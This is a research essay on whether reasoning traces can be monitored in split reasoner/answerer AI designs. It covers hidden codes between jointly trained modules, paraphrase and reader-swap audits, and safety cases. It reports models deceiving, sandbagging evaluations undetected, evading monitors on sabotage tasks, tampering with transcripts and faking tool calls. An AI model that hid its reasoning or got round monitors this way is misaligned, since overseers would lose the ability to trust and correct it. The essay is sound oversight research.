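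Demski is less willing to trust the reasoner if a developer trains the two models together, discards the answerer, and then trains the reasoner to behave well on its own. By then, the reasoner has had a lot of practice at working out what helps a deceptive answerer. He expects the final stage of training to remove some of this skill and leave some of it in a form that the reasoning no longer reveals.

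Another commenter's version avoids this by training only the answerer, not the reasoner. Demski conceded that he had neglected this distinction. A developer could first train the reasoner on problems with checkable answers, then freeze its weights and add an answerer, so the reasoner would never have learned to help that answerer. But the reasoner also couldn't learn from the finished product's successes and failures, and developers may not want to give that up.

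In defence of the split, a commenter pointed out that developers could still inspect the reasoning for signs of big problems. Demski replied that a developer who has promised never to train on the reasoning has few good responses to an alarming trace. The developer could discard the model, but he thinks the company would more likely make excuses because so much money is at stake. For a version of the split that deliberately trains the answerer to deceive, he compares inspecting the reasoning to checking whether a coin rigged to land on heads did so.

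Demski also suggests using the traces to select training data. The developer runs the pair on many examples, keeps only the honest ones and uses them to train a new system from the same starting point. This avoids repairing a model that has already learned to deceive, but choosing examples by their reasoning is a mild form of training on the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues similarly warn that using monitoring to find and fix flaws in training tasks may favour less revealing reasoning over several training runs.

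The accidents give only partial evidence on whether developers would act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all disclosed theirs, and OpenAI repeated its aim of not grading reasoning. But Anthropic found one error in Opus 4.6's training and still missed a much larger one. Redwood Research partly excuses this because Anthropic's claims about risk did not rely much on readable reasoning. A developer also gives up much less by admitting to a software error than by withdrawing a profitable model because its traces contain plans to deceive.

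### How weak must the answerer be?

The proposal assumes the answerer is too weak to scheme by itself, so any clever plan has to appear in the reasoning it reads. The commenter who debated Demski expected the answerer to be "quite dumb" and thought Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, might be good enough. Demski replied that his concerns were about what would happen as developers scaled up the design.

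This condition is not hard to meet, because a developer can improve the reasoner without improving the answerer. The experiments that gave traces to small models also suggest that a weak answerer need not reduce accuracy much. Those models were far weaker than the reasoners but did almost as well once they had a complete trace.

The reasoner is the bigger difficulty. As the commenter pointed out, if an answerer could scheme without writing anything down, the reasoner presumably could too. This worry was remote in 2024 but is less so now that GPT-6 Astra can do much more without written reasoning than earlier models could. Using a weak answerer limits what the answerer can plan in secret, but not what a strong reasoner can plan without writing or leave out of its trace.

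### An experiment or a safeguard?

Demski calls the split "great as a science experiment" but sees little sense in it as a safety method for deployment. The case for using it in experiments is much stronger than the case for relying on it for safety in deployment.

In an experiment, researchers can reward the answerer for concealing something and count how often the reasoning reveals it. They can then compare the pair with a single model trained on the same rewards. If the single model's reasoning reveals much less, shared weights probably cause much of the concealment. The result is useful even if the pair is deceptive, because nobody has to rely on its answers.

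In a deployed system, someone must also read the traces, compare them with the answers and have the authority to stop the system. Demski expects companies to hide the reasoning from users, who see only the answers of a model trained to please them, so honest reasoning helps users only if someone else checks it. Computation is a smaller obstacle. The developer has to keep two models in memory, and the answerer has to read the whole trace before it writes. But even running two equally large models side by side for every token would only double the computation, and a small answerer would add far less. Anthropic already passes its models' reasoning to a separate model for summaries, so some of the necessary software exists.

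There is also disagreement about whether developers should leave reasoning untrained at all. Demski argued, with what he called very low confidence, for discouraging other companies from following OpenAI in keeping safety training away from the chain of thought. In his view, deception is hard to remove once a model has learned it, so training should keep models far from it from the start. The Frontier Model Forum recommends roughly the practice he wanted to discourage, although it allows that future research may favour grading the steps of the reasoning even if this makes the reasoning somewhat harder to monitor.

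Google's run supports the forum on the narrower question, since the model mentioned its shortcuts less but did not take fewer of them when a penalty reached its reasoning. The run doesn't settle Demski's worry that a reasoner free from such penalties will get better at planning deception. The split also requires the trace to mean the same thing to a person and to the answerer, so one version of the proposal has a third model paraphrase the trace before the answerer reads it.

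## Can the reasoner and the reader come to share a code that people cannot read?

A reasoner and a reader could develop a private code if training rewards them for succeeding together. Something close to this has happened with pairs of small text classifiers, where the other network could infer the answer from which words the first one chose, even though those words did not explain it. Tests on recent language models have found no sign that the models rely much on such codes, but the tests mostly cover mathematics and examine single models that read their own reasoning.

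### A selector and a predictor

Researchers designed these classifiers to be easy to check. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) built a system like the one in the film-review example, with a selector network that picks words and a predictor network that decides from them. They tested it on beer reviews whose writers had also rated the beer's look, smell and feel in the mouth.

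Nobody told the selector which words to pick. Lei and colleagues trained both networks together to keep this cost low:

(ŷ − y)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|.

Here y is the reviewer's rating, ŷ is the predictor's guess, and zₜ is 1 if the selector picks word t and 0 if it doesn't. The first term penalises wrong guesses, the second penalises picking many words, and the third penalises scattered words, so the selector tends to pick phrases.

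The method worked well. For ratings of a beer's look, the selector picked 14 percent of the words, and 96 percent of those came from sentences people had marked as about appearance. But the formula only requires that the words let the predictor guess the rating, not that they be reasons for it.

### How meaningless words can signal the answer

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes how this can go wrong. Suppose the bank used such a system on letters from applicants, all of which began with "Dear" and ended with "Regards". The selector reads the whole letter, then picks "Dear" if it predicts a refusal and "Regards" if it predicts an approval. The predictor sees only that word and gets every decision right. The training loss is very low, but the only explanation the compliance officer gets for an approved loan is the word "Regards".

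This can happen without either network planning it. Early in training, the selector might by chance pick "Regards" slightly more often from successful letters. The predictor then learns to treat the word as a weak sign of approval. As a result, training favors picking it from such letters a little more, which strengthens the pattern.

Yu, Chang and colleagues found milder cases in real reviews. One reviewer called a beer "really cloudy" and "pretty gross", but one version of the system picked only a full stop, the word "looks" and two uses of "no".

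To measure the problem, they trained another classifier on the words the selector had left out. If the selector has picked the real evidence, this classifier should do poorly. The table shows percent accuracy on reviews cut down to the sentences about appearance, where guessing scores about 50. A classifier that read all the words scored 87.1.

| How the system picks words | Accuracy from the picked words | Accuracy from the words left out |
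|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.3 | 83.1 |
| Selector and predictor trained together | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| The same, but the selector receives a predicted answer first | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Predicted answer first, plus a third network | 85.3 | 73.6 |

In the third row, the predictor did almost as well as a classifier that saw the whole text, yet the words the selector left out were more informative than those left out by a random choice. The selector had conveyed the answer to the predictor while omitting most of the evidence. This row should worry an overseer most, because a reasoner that settles on an answer before it writes is in the same position as a selector that receives the answer first.

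Yu, Chang and colleagues propose the third network in the last row as a remedy. It predicts the answer from the words the selector leaves out, and training rewards the selector when that prediction is wrong. Adding this network lowered accuracy by 1.7 points and made the left-out words much less informative, but they still contained some evidence. People who saw only those words guessed the answer correctly 58 percent of the time, compared with 63.5 percent for the original two-network design.

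A simpler remedy is to train the selector and the predictor separately. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes this as a way to make training easier. Separate training also gives the two networks less opportunity to develop a shared code.

Separate training is easier to apply to language models than the third network is. The third network can check the words a selector leaves out, but a reasoner writes new text, so there is no obvious set of left-out words to check.

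### What makes a code more likely between language models

The classifiers were tiny by current standards, so applying their results to language models is extrapolation. But the conditions that produced meaningless selections can also occur in a split system.

Joint training is probably the most important factor in whether a shared code develops, because it lets the reasoner and the reader adapt to each other. If the developer freezes the reader and trains only the reasoner, the reasoner can still learn wording that happens to change that reader's decisions. A reader trained alone can learn to rely on accidental clues, for example that traces ending in refusal tend to be longer. Both are problems, but when one module is fixed, the two can't keep adapting to each other's changes.

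A split system can be less likely than an ordinary reasoning model to develop a code that people cannot read. A single model writes and reads its trace with the same weights, so training always changes the writer and the reader together. If the reader is a separate model with frozen weights, training changes only the writer, and the reader cannot adapt to it.

It also matters how the reader's mistakes reach the reasoner during training. If the hand-off consists of internal states, error signals can flow back through it, which is one reason the criteria for readable steps exclude such designs. Text blocks that route, because the system has to pick definite words. Lei and colleagues had the same difficulty with their selector and used a formula that is also the basis of much reinforcement learning for language models:

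∂E[cost]/∂θ = E[cost × ∂ log p(z | x)/∂θ].

In practice, the selector samples several selections z for a text x, and training makes those with lower loss more likely. Each attempt returns a single number, which gives much less information about how to shape a message than an error signal for every part of it would. This makes a code harder to find but does not rule one out. Yu, Chang and colleagues also trained their selector by sampling, and it still produced meaningless selections.

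Developers may also want to let error signals through. *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022) mentions a 2019 selector that used a different mathematical technique to let these signals pass through the selection, and performed better.

Reward pressure can also push a model towards such a code. A strict length limit favours packing more meaning into each word, and a penalty for stating certain things in the trace favours conveying them in some other way. A model can also respond to such a penalty by leaving the information out, but training would favour a code if the reader needed that information.

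### Why ordinary language may persist

Reasoners will probably keep writing mostly in ordinary language, because the language model reading their output learned from an enormous amount of human text and understands it best. A half-formed code would confuse the reader and lower the reward, so training would tend to discard it before it became useful. The beer-review networks had no comparable training on human text, so drifting away from normal usage would have hurt their performance far less.

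The argument is weaker against gradual change. Once an abbreviation is familiar, the reader can follow it with almost no extra effort, and the same is true of the next one. There is some sign of this drift in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the model's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon. A specialist can usually work out jargon, so it is not a code, but it makes a code harder to notice.

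Models are also getting better at deliberately shaping their reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is among the best the company has tested at controlling what its reasoning contains and at completing side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A deliberate code would require this kind of control, but a model can have the control without using a code.

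### Testing whether the exact wording matters

An overseer can look for a code without knowing what it is by using the paraphrase test that researchers have run on single models. Another model rewords the reasoning, and the reader decides again from the new version. If the decision stays the same, it didn't depend on the exact wording.

The test needs a baseline, because a reader that samples its answers will sometimes change its decision even when the trace is identical. Suppose the bank's reader changes its decision on 6 of 100 applications when it runs again on the same traces. Changes on 7 of 100 after rewording would then be very weak evidence that the wording affects the decision, but changes on 30 would need an explanation.

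Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, turn the comparison into a score. Let p be the probability of the original answer after the original trace, and p′ its probability after the reworded one. The score is

(log p′ − log p) / −(log p′ + log p).

The score is close to zero if rewording makes no difference and approaches −1 if rewording makes the answer very unlikely. It can exaggerate small changes when the model is nearly certain. A drop from 0.99 to 0.95 gives about −0.67, while a drop from 0.50 to 0.25 gives −0.33. An auditor should therefore look at the probabilities as well as the score.

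Rewording alone can't distinguish a healthy trace from one that the model ignores, because the answer stays the same in both cases. Liu and colleagues therefore add two tests. One removes the trace, and the other replaces it with reasoning about an unrelated problem. The table shows how they expect the probability of the answer to change.

| What the trace does | Trace removed | Trace reworded | Unrelated trace |
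|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the reasoning in plain language | Falls | Little change | Falls |
| Carries it in a code | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Only gives the model extra time to compute | Falls | Little change | Little change |
| Justifies an answer already chosen | Little change | Unpredictable | Unpredictable |

They tried the tests on versions of a small model that they had trained to reason in each of these ways. The rewording test detected the coded version, and two different paraphrasing models gave similar scores. But the signal was clearest early in training, and on one task it faded later. A single test at the end of training could therefore miss a code that earlier tests would have caught.

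In a split system, the same tests apply to the reader, and an auditor can run them without involving the reasoner. The bank's officer would also have to run the removal test, because if the reader sees the application file and decides from that, rewording the trace would not change its decisions, however strange the trace was.

### How well models tolerate rewording

Most open models cope fairly well with changes to their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine models at five points in their reasoning, altered the text in one of seven ways and let the models continue. For mathematics, they used 600 problems that every model could solve. They counted a model as having recovered if at least five of eight continuations reached the right answer.

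The models usually recovered, even from false statements and passages copied from Wikipedia. Rewording all the reasoning so far caused the most consistent drop in accuracy, even though this change was supposed to be harmless.

A more likely cause than a code is that the paraphrasing model removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check". These normally appear in about 15 percent of sentences, but they appeared in only 7 percent of the reworded text, and the models then continued in the same confident style. In seven of the nine models, the rest of the reasoning was also 22 to 62 percent shorter. When von Recum and colleagues added "Wait" after rewording an early part of the trace, the recovery rate on logic problems rose by 3 percentage points.

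A drop in performance after rewording can be a false alarm, because the paraphrase may have removed readable doubts such as "let me check" rather than a hidden signal. The test can't distinguish the two. An auditor could reduce the problem by instructing the paraphrasing model to preserve doubts and checking that it did.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test on a much stronger model that avoids this difficulty by retraining:

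1. Anthropic took 9,000 mathematics transcripts from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which had already been through most of its reinforcement learning.
2. Claude Sonnet 4, an older and weaker model, paraphrased the reasoning in one copy of the transcripts. The other copy kept the original wording.
3. Anthropic trained the base model, the version that has only learned to predict text, on each copy separately.
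4. It compared the two resulting models on mathematics problems.

The two models performed almost equally well. *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of the card, reports about 86 percent accuracy for both and 16 percent for a model trained on empty reasoning. Each model learned from its own style of text, so unfamiliar wording could not have lowered the accuracy of the one trained on paraphrases. Anthropic concludes that people can probably understand most of the information in the reasoning that the model uses for mathematics.

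This is the best evidence so far that a frontier model's reasoning is not in code, but it covers only mathematics, where plain notation already works very well and there is little to hide. The 9,000 training examples might also be too few for the base model to learn a subtle code, in which case both models would do equally well without it. Neither of the later system cards lists a repeat of the test in its table of contents, although Mythos 5 reasons in denser language.

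In its alignment risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it has little confidence that any frontier model's reasoning gives a complete picture, because models leave out important information. It claims only that if the text doesn't legibly contain some piece of information, the benefit the model gets from writing its reasoning probably doesn't come from that information. The model could still use it in the hidden computation behind each token. Recent Claude models even benefit slightly from meaningless filler such as "1 2 3" in place of reasoning, because the extra tokens give them more time for parallel computation, which rewording the text doesn't detect.

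### Paraphrasing every trace

A developer can also build a paraphraser into the system, so that the reader only receives reworded traces. The paraphraser is the third model in the extended version of Kokotajlo's proposal. It works best if the developer also uses it during training, because a signal in the exact wording would then rarely reach the reader. Training would therefore rarely reward such a signal, and it would have little chance to develop.

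The paraphrasing model has to be good enough to change more than a few words, since any wording it copies may keep its hidden meaning. Its weights also have to stay fixed while the reasoner and reader are trained. If they are updated to help the reader decide correctly, the paraphrasing model may learn to preserve the hidden signals it is meant to remove.

Rewording can also lose information that the reader needs. Suppose the bank's reasoner writes that the applicant's income is "probably still €3,000, though the payslip is old", and the reworded version states that it is €3,000. The reader would approve with more confidence than the evidence supports. Von Recum and colleagues found that their paraphrasing model tended to remove expressions of doubt, which suggests that this danger is real.

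The extra computation for paraphrasing is a smaller obstacle, at least for short passages. According to rud.is (2026), a personal blog, Anthropic's August risk report describes a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, that already rewrites passages of 50 to 500 tokens that Claude Fable 5 writes between tool uses. Haiku shortens them to make it harder for other developers to train models on them. A full reasoning trace can be many times longer, and the reader would have to wait while the paraphrasing model rewrote it.

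When Anthropic trained models on transcripts protected by this rewriting and by summaries of the reasoning, the models improved clearly less at coding and cybersecurity. Anthropic intends the protection to remove useful detail, but a reader needs that detail to make a good decision.

The most basic limit is that a faithful paraphrase preserves meaning, including any code carried in the meaning. A trace always leaves out some true facts, and the choice of which to include can become a signal, as the choice between "Dear" and "Regards" did. If the bank's reasoner came to mention an applicant's profession only when it favoured refusal, every faithful paraphrase would keep the profession, and a person would see an ordinary, accurate sentence.

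### Giving the trace to an unrelated reader

An overseer can reveal this kind of coded signal by giving the same trace to a model that never trained with the reasoner. The new reader would treat the applicant's profession as just a fact about the applicant, so the two readers' decisions should differ.

Two readers might also differ on the same set of traces because one is better than the other, so comparing them on that set alone isn't enough. Adding a second reasoner makes the comparison fairer. For example, Von Recum and colleagues had three models finish each other's reasoning from 30 percent of the way through. The table gives the percentage of problems on which most continuations were right.

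| Model that finished the trace | Begun by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Begun by R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Begun by QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.3 | 67.5 | 67.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.8 | 94.0 | 93.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 97.1 | 98.4 | 99.3 |

The model that finishes the trace makes a large difference, and the one that began it makes very little. If models wrote in private codes, each should do unusually well with its own traces. For any two models, the advantage is the sum of their scores on their own traces minus the sum of their scores on each other's. For the smallest and largest models, that is

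(65.3 + 99.3) − (97.1 + 67.1) = 0.4 points.

For the other two pairs, the advantage is 1.0 and 1.1 points, small enough that a slight difference in style could explain it. However, the experiment would miss many codes, because every model could already solve these problems alone and so depended little on the part of the trace it received. Two of the three models also learned their reasoning from the same model, DeepSeek-R1, and might share its habits.

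The overseer could use the same calculation to test a reasoner and reader that a developer has trained together, comparing them with an unrelated reader and a copy of the reasoner from before the joint training. Suppose the trained pair gets 90 percent of cases right, the trained reasoner gets 70 percent with the unrelated reader, and the earlier reasoner gets 80 percent with either reader. The trained pair's advantage is then (90 + 80) − (70 + 80) = 20 points. That would be a strong reason to investigate.

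A trained reader could outperform an unrelated one even if it shares no code with the reasoner. The reasoner may have stopped explaining the bank's lending rules because its usual reader has already learned them. To check, the overseer could give the unrelated reader the rules and run the test again. If the gap remained, and the trained reader's decisions stayed the same when the reasoning was reworded, the overseer would next examine which facts the reasoner mentions and when.

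## What must oversight of such a system check?

An overseer who relies on a model's reasoning traces has to check whether, and in which cases, the module that makes the final decision depends on them. This requires experiments on that module, a full record of what passed between the components, and separate evidence about each component, because even a careful reading of the traces can't settle the question.

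### An audit in eight steps

The causal diagram shows the routes by which information can reach the decision. An auditor can list them for a particular system and then block or alter them one at a time. The bank's compliance officer would work in this order:

1. List every input the reader receives. Besides the trace, these may include the application file, the developer's instructions, stored memories, tool results and the reasoner's internal states. The list shows which routes exist but not which ones matter.
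2. Log the exact hand-off. Software may trim, reorder or summarise a trace before the reader gets it, so the officer needs the version that arrived as well as the one the reasoner wrote. The log can't show whether the reader used it.
3. Run the reader with the trace blanked. If the decision changes, the reader needed something from the trace. If it stays the same, the reader could have reached it from other inputs, but this doesn't prove that it did.
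4. Swap in a trace with the opposite conclusion. If the decision follows, the trace can override the reader's other inputs. The reader may have followed the argument or only copied its last line, and deleting the conclusion would help to tell these apart.
5. Withhold the question and keep the trace. An unchanged decision suggests that the trace was enough by itself. The trace may simply repeat the file, though, so the reader may still have ignored the argument.
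6. Inspect the reader's own reasoning, if it writes any. It may mention an influence that the trace doesn't, such as the branch manager's note. If it doesn't mention the note, the note may still have had an effect.
7. Keep the rejected traces as well as the chosen ones. They show what the reasoner tends to write and what the selector tends to discard, which matters because selection can make a rare behaviour common. They don't show why the winner won.
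8. Repeat the tests when either component changes, because the results describe only the pair that the officer tested.

If she suspects a private code, she can add the paraphrase and reader-replacement tests.

The log is especially valuable after something goes wrong. In July 2026, several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026), policy analyst Peter Wildeford says that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Ryan Greenblatt as saying that the models were very interested in tampering with their transcripts and faked tool calls as part of this. Neither the reasoner nor the reader should therefore have access to the software that writes the log.

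### An illustrative audit of 1,000 cases

In this example with invented figures, the bank's reader receives the application file and one trace, and can only approve or decline. The officer reruns 1,000 past cases. When she blanks the trace, 380 decisions change. When she replaces it with one that argues for the opposite decision, the reader makes that decision in 300 cases.

These totals don't show how far the two groups overlap. The 300 could all be among the 380 or all among the 620, so the number of cases in which at least one test changed the decision could be anywhere from 380 to 680. The officer therefore needs both results for each case:

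| | Follows the swapped trace | Doesn't follow it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanking changes the decision | 240 | 140 | 380 |
| Blanking doesn't change it | 60 | 560 | 620 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

In 240 cases, the reader's decision depended on the trace and followed whichever way it argued, which is the best situation for a monitor. In another 140, the decision depended on something in the original trace, but the reader did not follow the opposite argument, perhaps because the file contradicted it. Some of these changes in decision may also be artefacts, since a reader given an empty trace might decline by default.

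In the 620 cases, the reader would have made the same decision if the reasoner had written nothing. If a monitor reads only the reasoner's trace, a harmless trace therefore gives little assurance that the decision had harmless grounds, and correcting an alarming trace might not change the outcome.

Suppose the postcode caused 50 wrongful refusals. In 20 of them, the reasoner used the postcode and wrote it in the trace. In the other 30, the reader got it from the file. A monitor that catches 90 percent of the problems in traces would find 18 of the 50 refusals, or 36 percent, but it would still score 90 percent if it were evaluated on traces alone.

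The trace may have influenced a decision even if removing it leaves the decision unchanged, because the trace and the file may each have been enough to produce that decision. Suppose the file records a recent bankruptcy, and the trace argues for refusal because of it. The reader declines when given only the file, and also when given only the trace. Someone who looked at each test separately might wrongly conclude that neither input mattered.

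To find out whether the file or the trace alone is enough to produce a refusal, the officer has to run the reader with both inputs, with only the file, with only the trace, and with neither. If the reader declines in the first three conditions and approves in the last, each input was sufficient on its own. If it also declines with neither, it may refuse whenever information is missing, so the refusals with one input prove little. Even the first result doesn't show whether the reader relied on the file, the trace, or both in the original run.

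In the 60 cases in the lower left of the table, the reader didn't need the trace, but the swap shows that a bad trace would have reversed the decision. An officer who ran only the blanking test would wrongly conclude that a bad trace could do no harm in these cases.

To make the figures more reliable, the officer needs the same baseline as for the paraphrase test. If 5 percent of decisions change when the reader runs again on identical inputs, chance could account for around 50 of the 380 changes. She should also report results by type of case, because a single average can hide different patterns. Cheng and colleagues' readers mostly copied answers on competition mathematics but used their own knowledge on MMLU-Pro. Harmful decisions may also be rare and unlike the routine ones that dominate the average.

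### An oversight module that acts on candidate answers

Another approach is to train the reasoner to show its current answer as it reasons. Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, did this with two open models of 8 and 9 billion parameters. They cut off existing traces after each step, made the model answer at that point, and inserted the answer into the trace wherever it had changed. They then trained the model on the edited traces.

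The trained model writes a special marker before each new candidate answer, then another marker to show whether it will continue or stop. A separate oversight module reads the trace and can act at these points. The training did not reduce accuracy:

| | Qwen3-8B | With markers | GLM-Z1-9B | With markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, problems solved | 62.5% | 69.2% | 54.4% | 56.7% |
| Cooking game, games won | 53.3% | 56.7% | 36.6% | 46.7% |

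Cui and colleagues trained a module to save tokens by stopping the reasoner once the right answer had appeared, or as early as possible if it never would. On AIME, the module avoided up to half of the wasted tokens when it received only the candidate answers and the number of lines between them. When it received the full reasoning, it learned to stop just before the reasoner would have stopped anyway, and it was much worse at abandoning attempts that would never reach the right answer. The version that saved more tokens therefore never read the reasoning, which is what a chain-of-thought monitor examines.

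The safety test used a grid game in which the agent collects objects while avoiding hazards such as lava. A language-model module was poor at telling safe moves from unsafe ones. Its best F1 score, which combines how many cases a classifier catches with how often its labels are right, was 66 percent with the markers and 49 percent without them. A module that used simple rules based on what happened in earlier games scored 99.54 percent.

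When the reasoner chose an unsafe move, the rule-based module replaced it with the most recent safe candidate, or with no move if there wasn't one. More than 80 percent of the traces that ended in an unsafe move contained a safe candidate. The agent broke far fewer rules and its success rate rose from 46 to 96 percent, but its average reward before penalties fell from 4.64 to 3.99. Cui and colleagues ran 30 test scenarios once each. Few real tasks have such reliable rules for what is unsafe.

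The separate module does more than monitor the model's reasoning, because it can carry out a move that the model considered and rejected. The reasoning trace then ends with an argument for a move that the system did not make. An auditor who had the trace but no record of the substitution would misunderstand the decision.

Cui and colleagues argue that their design avoids the question of faithfulness because nobody has to interpret the reasoning. That is reasonable for blocking moves that a rule can recognise, but it doesn't help the compliance officer, who needs to know why the bank refused an applicant. The module also has limited power to make a model reconsider. When researchers tried to make Qwen3-8B continue reasoning on AIME problems, it did so only 31 percent of the time and never changed its answer.

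### Separate evidence for each component

Oversight must check separately whether a reasoning trace faithfully reflects the model's computation and whether a monitor can use it, because evidence of one doesn't establish the other. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* supports this with two case studies.

In one experiment, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model looked for security flaws in code. Probes could detect the main steps of its reasoning in its internal states, though a classifier using only the text did about as well. Altering the states along one of the probes' directions changed 15 of 59 verdicts, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is modest evidence that the internal states behind the stated reasoning affected the verdicts.

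Three language models then judged whether the analyses were correct, with access to the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer. They chose the right one of three grades 42 percent of the time, whereas always choosing "correct" would have been right 53 percent of the time. Across three reasoning models, they marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. The test set deliberately included many cases that a monitor had found hard, so the judges may do better on ordinary cases. Their poor performance had little to do with whether the traces were faithful.

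The other study gave a model factual questions with a note in which a professor endorsed a wrong answer. A monitor correctly identified whether the note had changed the answer in all 22 test cases, but a rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so reading the trace had no measurable benefit. Seven attempts to find a compact mechanism inside the model failed.

The paper proposes that anyone who makes a claim about oversight should list the links the claim depends on and mark each as supported, unsupported or assumed. A conclusion is "licensed" if evidence supports every link, "conditionally licensed" if it rests on an untested assumption, and ruled out if any link is unsupported. In the paper's example, nobody had tested the link from trace to output, so it counts as assumed.

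A split system needs more links, because the reader has its own computation and may write its own reasoning. At the bank, the list might look like this:

| Link | How to test it | Status after the illustrative audit |
|---|---|---|
| From the reasoner's computation to its trace | Change one fact in the file, and check whether the trace mentions it when the conclusion changes | Assumed |
| From the trace to the reader's decision | Blank and swap the trace | Supported in some cases, unsupported as a general claim |
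| From the reader's computation to its own reasoning | Add a note that should not matter, and check whether the reader mentions it when the decision changes | Assumed |
| From the text to the monitor's verdict | Test the monitor on new cases, against a rule that sees only the decision | Assumed |

The bank could tell applicants that the trace drove their decision only in the kinds of case where both tests supported this, and only if the reasoner's trace is faithful. Evidence about one component doesn't apply to the other. Even if a developer proved that its reasoner's trace omits nothing, the bank would still not know how the reader treats postcodes.

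### What a safety case would have to add

A safety case is a step-by-step argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Schulz (2025) proposes one in two parts in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*. The developer first shows that the model can't do anything catastrophic without its chain of thought, then shows that a monitor would detect any dangerous reasoning in it.

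The safety case doesn't require the trace to be completely faithful. The trace may contain irrelevant text, and the model may do harmless work without writing it down, as long as it can't plan a catastrophe without visible reasoning. The safety case can also hold if the reader ignores the trace, but the developer would have to show that the reader can't cause a catastrophe without visible reasoning either.

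Oversight needs to test the reader alone, the reasoner alone, and the two together. If the reasoner passes on internal states, the pair might be able to carry out a long hidden computation even though each component is harmless alone. The pair still needs testing if the reasoner passes on only text, because a trace that looks innocent to the monitor could prompt the reader to do something dangerous.

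Schulz describes two ways to get such tests wrong. A tester can overestimate what a model can do without a chain of thought if the model reasons in its answer instead. At the bank, a reader with its reasoning switched off might work through the case in the refusal letter. A tester can also underestimate the model by blanking the trace, which removes the extra computation that filler text allows, so a tester should also try filler of the same length. The model might also deliberately underperform.

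Monitoring would have to cover everything the reader receives and writes before its action takes effect. When testing a system that will be widely deployed, Schulz would also give the model every advantage a prompt can provide, such as a description of the monitor and advice on evading it. When the reasoner and reader are separate, testers could ask the reasoner to pass the reader a forbidden instruction without the monitor detecting it.

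These conditions are getting harder to meet. Pachocki and his colleagues at OpenAI call monitorability a core part of the company's safety cases. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in adversarial tests, GPT-6 Astra underperformed on evaluations without being detected and sometimes evaded internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI has found no sign of reasoning hidden within ordinary text, and infers that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. A reader module's final decision may well be one of those tasks.

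Developers also have to show that the oversight works. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) includes the objection that Google DeepMind asserted that its oversight works instead of demonstrating it. The review adds that AI systems may help write the monitors and logging software that later oversee AI. A split system could have the same weakness if one model serves as reasoner, reader and monitor, since a single flaw could then affect all three roles.

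A safety case can also go out of date. On 2 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Anyone who relies on a split system should therefore set a minimum in advance, such as the share of high-risk decisions that must depend on the trace, and stop relying on the safety case if a new version falls below it.

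### What researchers want developers to disclose

Outsiders can't begin this audit unless they know what passes between the components. In September 2026, Redwood Research asked AI companies for three kinds of information:

- externally verified reports on how far their architectures allow unwritten reasoning, with opaque serial depth as the suggested measure;
- their evidence on monitorability, with outside experts able to see the unredacted results and run their own experiments;
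- a policy on which architectures they consider risky and how they weigh performance against monitorability.

The requests cover every general-purpose model, including internal prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public models from six months earlier. Redwood Research wants the evidence and outside reviews at regular intervals, such as every six months.

Of its questions, those about communication matter most for split systems. Companies should ideally say whether their agents communicate through internal states, whether shared memories are stored as internal states, and whether agents receive parts of each other's key-value caches. The answers would show whether a system has a text bottleneck, but not whether the reader also sees the original question or how much it relies on the reasoning trace.

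The UK institute had made related recommendations in May 2026. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and concluded that current oversight depends on properties that are likely to erode. In a summary, Taylor recommends that developers state which properties their safety claims rely on and forecast whether those properties will last, so that safety arguments "do not silently expire". Taylor also recommends that they keep memory and reasoning in text where possible, and keep logs detailed enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four things to oversee: communication between agents, internal states, chains of thought and actions.

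### What developers publish now

Developers publish more about monitorability than about architecture. Frontier Model Forum recommends that they report monitorability scores alongside their models. OpenAI did disclose Astra's decline in monitorability, but its safety overview doesn't describe Astra's architecture. The public learned about the looped design from a press report. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, then said on social media that Astra's depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had asked developers to report such changes in the 2025 paper he co-wrote.

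The statement is useful, but outsiders can't verify it. Greenblatt notes that it would also be true if the number of loops were adjustable and OpenAI had set it low for now but could easily raise it. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* reports that Astra, tested on chained arithmetic with no written reasoning, could handle problems about four times as long as the next-best OpenAI model could. This doesn't contradict Pachocki, since a model can improve for other reasons, but it is a good reason to ask for verification. The depths of closed models are otherwise unknown. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that every open model that reasons in text has a depth of 17,000 operations or less, and would be surprised if a closed one had more than twice that.

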